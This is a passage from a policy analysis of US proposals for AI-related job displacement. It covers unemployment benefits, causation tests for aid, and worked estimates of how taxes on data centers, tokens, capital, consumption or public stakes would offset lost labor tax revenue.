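Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer, in *The Impact of the Potential Duration of Unemployment Benefits on the Duration of Unemployment* (1990), estimated that each additional week of available benefits lengthened recipients' unemployment by 0.16–0.20 weeks. By that estimate, extending benefits from 26 to 52 weeks would add four or five weeks to the average spell. The effect seems to be smaller in a recession, when jobs are scarce. Jesse Rothstein found in *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search in the Great Recession* (2011) that the very long benefit extensions during that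 recession raised the unemployment rate by only 0.1–0.5 percentage points. At least half of that increase came from people who would otherwise have stopped looking for work.

In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) likewise calls the effects "generally limited" and adds that they would matter less if AI made jobs permanently scarce. The evidence supports extending benefits when unemployment is high, but it is weaker for replacing 75% of pay in a strong job market. Someone who had earned $500 a week would get $375 and, after paying for childcare and travel, might gain little by returning to work.

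### Should workers have to prove that AI was the cause?

Some proposals would reserve extra help for people displaced by AI. Wyden's bill would pay them "Transition Wages" while they retrain, which Blake says could last up to 26 additional weeks. Third Way would offer wage insurance to older workers who take a pay cut because of AI. Marinescu proposes "AI Adjustment Insurance" that combines longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance.

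Trade assistance shows what a test of cause involves. Workers or their representatives petitioned the Labor Department, and an investigator with subpoena power decided whether imports had caused the layoffs at their workplace. The department has approved about 61% of petitions since the program began. Hyman and colleagues note that investigators needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, so two similar workers could receive different decisions.

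Layoffs caused by AI would be harder to identify than layoffs caused by imports. Customs officials count imports, but even an honest employer may not know how many layoffs AI caused. A translation agency that never used AI could also close because its clients had switched to chatbots.

*Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an essay in The Argument, argues that if Congress targeted aid at workers displaced by AI, it would probably help the wrong people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist, but demand for radiologists has since grown, so a subsidy for displaced radiologists would have been wasted. The essay says "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and recommends repairing ordinary unemployment insurance instead. The Economic Policy Institute adds that a stand-alone AI program would be vulnerable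 whenever Congress had to renew it, as Trade Adjustment Assistance was in 2022.

The best argument for basing aid on the cause of a job loss is that it would limit the cost. Trade assistance spent $441 million on 21,286 participants in 2021, or about $20,700 each, while regular unemployment benefits cost roughly $6,500 per recipient in 2025. Giving the trade package to all 5.3 million people who received regular benefits would cost about $110 billion a year, so Congress would need some way to limit it.

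But it could limit the package using facts that officials can check, such as years in the last job, enrollment in a course, or the size of the pay cut. Wage insurance already does this in part, since people who find equally well-paid work receive nothing. These rules would give some help to people who lost their jobs for other reasons, but that seems a small drawback compared with thousands of disputes about whether AI caused a layoff. A jobseeker's allowance should not depend on proving AI's role either, because a graduate who was never hired has no layoff to investigate.

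## Should taxes change if AI replaces labor?

Better benefits for displaced workers would cost money, while AI might shrink the wages that supply most federal revenue. According to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), about three-quarters of that revenue comes from labor. Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of federal revenue and individual income taxes 49%, and only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income.

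The commission's interim report would have to estimate federal revenue five and ten years ahead and comment on how AI is likely to affect it. This would take more than a reliable job forecast, because revenue also depends on who receives the money that employers stop paying in wages and how heavily the government taxes that money.

### Following the money from one job

Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earns $80,000 a year with an AI service that costs $30,000 a year. The government loses $12,240 in payroll taxes, half of which came from the firm and half from the worker. It also loses about $8,800 in federal income tax, if the worker was single and took the standard deduction. The firm had been spending $86,120 on the job, including its half of the payroll taxes, so its profit rises by $56,120. The 21% corporate tax on that increase is about $11,800, which leaves the government about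 $9,200 short.

Other people then pay tax too. The firm's shareholders gain about $44,300 after corporate tax. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes an effective rate of 9% on such gains for well-off households, because owners can put off the tax until they sell and heirs can avoid much of it. Suppose also that the AI vendor spends a third of its $30,000 on staff and a third on computing, and keeps a third as profit. Taxes on its profit and on its staff's pay, at the same rate as on the lost job, add about $4,500. The displaced worker may also find another job, which this example assumes pays $60,000.

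| Step | Change in federal taxes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's payroll taxes end | −$12,200 | −$12,200 |
| Worker's income tax ends | −$8,800 | −$21,000 |
| Firm pays tax on its higher profit | +$11,800 | −$9,200 |
| Shareholders pay tax on their gain | +$4,000 | −$5,200 |
| AI vendor and its staff pay tax | +$4,500 | −$700 |
| Worker takes a job at $60,000 | +$14,200 | +$13,500 |

How much the government loses depends most on the worker's next job. If the worker stays unemployed, or takes a job that someone else would have filled, the government loses about $700. It collects about 17.5% of the economy's output in taxes, so $4,000 of extra output elsewhere would offset that loss.

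The corporate taxes in the table are also uncertain. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A profitable firm can reduce its taxable income by buying equipment and deducting the cost immediately. Ramzanali cites an effective federal rate of 2.4% for Microsoft. If neither the firm nor the vendor paid corporate tax, the $13,500 gain would almost disappear, even though the worker had found another job.

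Even with a total close to zero, Social Security could lose money. It received $9,920 of the $12,240 in payroll taxes, and it gets no share of the corporate tax. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects the program's retirement fund to run out of reserves in 2032, as AEI notes. That is also the first year the commission would have to estimate if the bill became law in 2027. The 2032 date gives Congress a deadline for dealing with payroll taxes that it doesn't have for AI itself.

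### What the official projections assume

In its latest ten-year projections, CBO (2026) puts federal revenue at $5.6 trillion in 2026, or 17.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), rising to 17.8% in 2036. AI has little effect on these figures. Fortune (2026) reported that CBO assumes AI will make GDP 1% higher in 2036 than it would otherwise have been. If this extra GDP were taxed at the average rate, it would add about $80 billion to revenue of some $8.2 trillion.

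The Trump administration assumes the economy will grow 3% a year, compared with the 2% that others assume, and AI seems to be a significant part of the reason, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). An extra point of growth would make the economy about 10% larger after ten years and add more than $800 billion to revenue in 2036. The commission's answer could therefore depend mostly on the growth rate it assumes.

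Dynan and colleagues, including a former CBO director, estimated how larger effects would change the federal debt over 30 years. In their mildest scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP ends up 16% higher, but revenue as a share of GDP rises by only 0.14 percentage points. Debt as a share of GDP ends up 39 percentage points lower than CBO projects, mainly because spending on federal programs grows more slowly than the economy, which Congress might well not allow.

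In Dynan and colleagues' most drastic scenario, GDP ends up 35% higher, millions of people lose their jobs permanently, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Debt is lower by 49% of GDP, the same as in a scenario with half the productivity boost where the richest fifth gains through both pay and investments. Dynan and colleagues assume the extra capital income is taxed at 15%, compared with an average of 25.9% for all income in the richest fifth. At 25.9%, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

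The 15% rate depends on some guesses. It starts from two other rates. The rate for new investments that only just break even is 10%, based on CBO's estimates of about 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings. The rate for existing assets and unusually high profits is 28%, which combines corporate and shareholder taxes. Assuming that half of AI's extra capital income comes from each source gives 19%, which is reduced to 15% to allow for evasion. If all of it came from unusually high profits, the rate before allowing for evasion would be 28%, slightly more than the 25.9% average, so even a large shift from wages to profits would not necessarily reduce the government's share.

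S. 4046 would have the commission say whether revenue will "increase or decrease" but doesn't specify whether to measure it in dollars or as a share of GDP. In the most drastic scenario, output would be $135 with AI for every $100 without it. If the government collected 18% of the first $100 and 15% of the other $35, revenue would rise from $18 to about $23 but fall from 18% to 17% of GDP, so the commission could correctly give either answer. A reintroduced bill should have the commission use both measures, under several assumptions about growth and wages.

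Labor's share of income may not fall much. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, a blog post from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Long (2026) calls concern about the tax base "likely overstated" and advises Congress not to base changes in what it taxes on the assumption that wages will shrink.

### Does the tax code favor machines over people?

Taxes can also affect whether a firm replaces a worker with a machine. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, estimated that the effective tax rate on labor was 25.5–33.5%, while the rate on equipment and software had fallen to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. If a worker and a machine could do a task equally well at the same cost before tax, the machine would be much cheaper after tax, so the firm would automate without any gain in efficiency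 for society.

They calculated that the best balance of taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by about 4%, assuming that investment responds only moderately to taxes. If higher taxes drove a lot of investment abroad, the best tax on capital would be lower.

Defenders of the present rules argue that letting a firm deduct the cost of a server immediately treats it the same as wages, which the firm deducts in the year it pays them. In their view, the imbalance comes from taxing workers' pay, and Congress could reduce it by cutting payroll taxes. Social Security and Medicare would then need another source of money.

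Two theoretical studies support a limited tax on robots. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles assumed that robots replace workers in routine jobs, that people already in those jobs cannot switch, and that younger people can choose other work. Under these assumptions, the government should tax robots while the current routine workers are still working, then let the tax fall to zero as they retire. If AI displaces one occupation after another, the reason for the tax would keep recurring.

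In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used evidence on how industrial robots had changed wages at different levels to calculate a robot tax of 1–3.7%, assuming the government already redistributes through an income tax. Their case for the tax depends on robots widening the gap between high and low earners. So far AI seems to have narrowed the gap between routine and other workers, according to *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026). In that paper's model, taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers and others in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual work.

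In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) model a more distant future in which machines can do nearly all valuable work. They assume competitive markets, constant tax rates and equal cash payments to everyone. In the model, as capital's share of income approaches 100%, the most that any tax on labor can raise approaches zero. They conclude that the government should then rely mainly on taxing consumption, and that if AI systems later used much of the economy's output themselves, it should tax those systems' capital directly, at about 4% a year in a simple version of the model.

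Labor taxes could raise as much as they do now even if labor's share of income fell a long way. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives the maximum labor tax revenue as a share of GDP as (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)), where *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly taxable labor responds to taxes. If *ε* is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, the maximum is 46% of GDP. The federal government now raises about 13% of GDP from labor, and the maximum would fall to that level only when labor's share of income was about 14%. But revenue would fall well before then if wages shrank and Congress left tax rates alone.

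### What each option would raise

The next table applies five possible tax changes to the $80,000 job. The rates are only examples, and the figures exclude changes in behavior and in shareholders' existing taxes.

| Option | Extra revenue from the example |
|---|---|
| Spread deductions for servers over five years | About $200 |
| Tax AI services at 10% | $2,400 a year |
| Raise the corporate tax rate from 21% to 28% | $4,600 a year |
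| Tax consumption at 10% | Up to $3,700 a year, once shareholders spend their gain |
| Take half the vendor's shares | Up to $4,000 a year, if it pays out its profit |

### Ending the tax break for data centers

The first option would raise little in the long run because it mostly changes when companies pay tax. If the vendor spends $10,000 on servers and deducts the cost immediately, it saves $2,100 in tax that year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it $420 a year instead, and at 5% interest the delay would cost it about $190. Senator Warner's transition fund bill, S. 5054, would suspend immediate deductions for five years, so some of its early revenue would be tax that companies would otherwise have paid later.

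Defining an AI data center is also difficult. According to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, Warner's bill covers facilities that use at least 20% of their capacity or activity for AI, but exempts buildings with a high environmental rating. A cloud company could avoid coverage by keeping AI work at 19% in each of several buildings. The share would also be hard to measure because it might change every hour.

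Senator Wyden's staff proposed in August to end the same deduction for data centers, withdraw two other tax breaks and add a tax on operators' gross receipts. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, would charge data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. She expects the charge to raise $1.76 billion a year, about 0.03% of federal revenue.

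The Tax Foundation objects that neither Warner's nor Wyden's plan covers data centers abroad, so companies might build there instead. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also worries about blocking data centers, but he would end all their subsidies because demand is strong enough for companies to build without subsidies. Removing a small timing advantage seems unlikely to drive away many data centers, but a large tax on receipts or electricity would be riskier.

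### Taxing AI use

A token tax would apply to tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, each typically part of a word. In the example, a 10% tax on the AI service would raise $3,000, or about $2,400 after the firm deducted it from its taxable profits. The firm would still save over $53,000 by replacing the worker. The tax would have to be about 187% to remove the saving. Gordon and Patel describe this trade-off in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*: a tax high enough to discourage AI use shrinks its own base, and a lower one does little to slow AI.

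Korinek and Lockwood accept a tax on AI tokens for consumers but would exempt businesses, because taxing tools used in production raises costs throughout the supply chain and slows productivity growth. They oppose taxes on computing and robots for now for the same reason. But the exemption would cover businesses that replace workers with AI, so the tax would help pay for benefits without affecting most decisions to replace workers. Korinek was an unpaid adviser to Anthropic at the time, although Anthropic had no say in the analysis.

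In August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a token tax whose rate would depend on the unemployment rate. Sara Jacobs, who co-leads the House commission bill, joined him, according to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Linking the tax to unemployment would raise more money when more people needed help. But an ordinary recession could also raise the tax, and the tax might fail to respond to a fall in hiring, as might a benefit trigger based on the same figure.

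A token tax would also need rules for companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. No vendor bills them for that use, so the government would have to measure it directly or leave it untaxed.

### The three taxes in Kelly's bill

According to Roll Call, Senator Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would create three taxes on the largest technology companies: on digital advertising revenue, on AI use (based on the data generated), and on AI firms' "excess profits". The money would go into Kelly's fund for workers. Repaying the Treasury's initial $30 billion over ten years would take $3 billion a year, plus interest, before the fund could pay for anything new.

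The advertising tax looks like the most dependable source of revenue, since companies such as Google and Meta already earn a lot from advertising. But it has little to do with job displacement, and the companies might pass it on to advertisers. The tax on AI use would have the same problems as a token tax. Covering business customers could raise costs throughout the economy, while exempting them would miss most workplace AI.

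An excess profits tax is attractive in theory because it takes only returns above what investors need to invest. If a data center has to earn 7% to attract money and earns 30%, the government can tax part of the other 23 points without making the project unprofitable. In practice, investors may need a high return on one project to make up for the risk of losing everything on others. The leading AI companies also have no profits to tax yet. In *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, a criticism of Kelly's earlier roadmap, the columnist Robb called the premise of oversized profits "at least premature."

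A tax on AI companies' profits could also miss the companies that gain most from replacing workers. In the example, the AI vendor earns $10,000 and the firm that cut the job earns an extra $56,120. If competition keeps AI prices low, most of the gains will go to AI companies' customers.

### Taxing profits, investments and consumption

A general increase in taxes on capital would not require a definition of AI and would reach the firm in the example. Gordon and Patel prefer this approach to a special AI tax. Their options include higher corporate and capital gains rates and an end to the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. ITEP, a research group that favors higher taxes on the wealthy, also declines to endorse a single AI tax in *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026), and recommends stronger taxes on rich investors and large corporations.

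The case against higher taxes on capital is that they would reduce saving and investment, and that multinational companies could report more of their profits abroad. Dynan and colleagues warn that, without international coordination, these taxes would raise less revenue and reduce growth more. A corporate tax that exempted ordinary returns and fell mainly on high profits would discourage investment less, but it would also raise less revenue.

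A consumption tax is harder to avoid by moving a company abroad, because it applies where people buy things. It would also reach the owners of AI companies when they spent their gains, whatever the source. But owners who reinvested most of their money would pay little for years, while an unemployed person would pay immediately. If someone spent a $600 weekly benefit entirely on taxed goods, a 10% tax would cut its buying power to about $545. The government could prevent that loss by exempting a basic amount of spending or sending everyone a payment, but either would use up part of the revenue.

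### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, that would give a public fund half of each company. The fund's stake would rise in value with AI and pay nothing if the companies failed. Dynan and colleagues point out that a tax paid in stock would be harder to avoid than a profits tax. Companies arrange their accounts to report less profit to the tax authorities, but they still want to pay their owners, which would include the fund.

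A 50% stake would greatly reduce what investors could earn from a new AI company. The tax would apply to any company that reached $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Newsday. A company with sales of $190 million would have a strong reason to stop growing, split up or move abroad. Officials would also have to separate the AI business at companies like Google or Microsoft from everything else. A government that owned half of an industry might hesitate to regulate it strictly, since strict rules could reduce the value of its shares.

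A smaller stake, bought at market prices, would avoid most of the harm to investment. But the government would have to borrow or raise taxes to buy it, and would lose money if AI shares fell. It would also have to decide whether to vote its shares or remain a passive investor.

Congressional Republicans have said little about AI taxes. Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC told Leddy he was "not hearing anything" from them. But President Trump and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both shown interest in giving the public a stake in AI. A bipartisan commission might therefore find it easier to discuss a modest public stake than a new tax.
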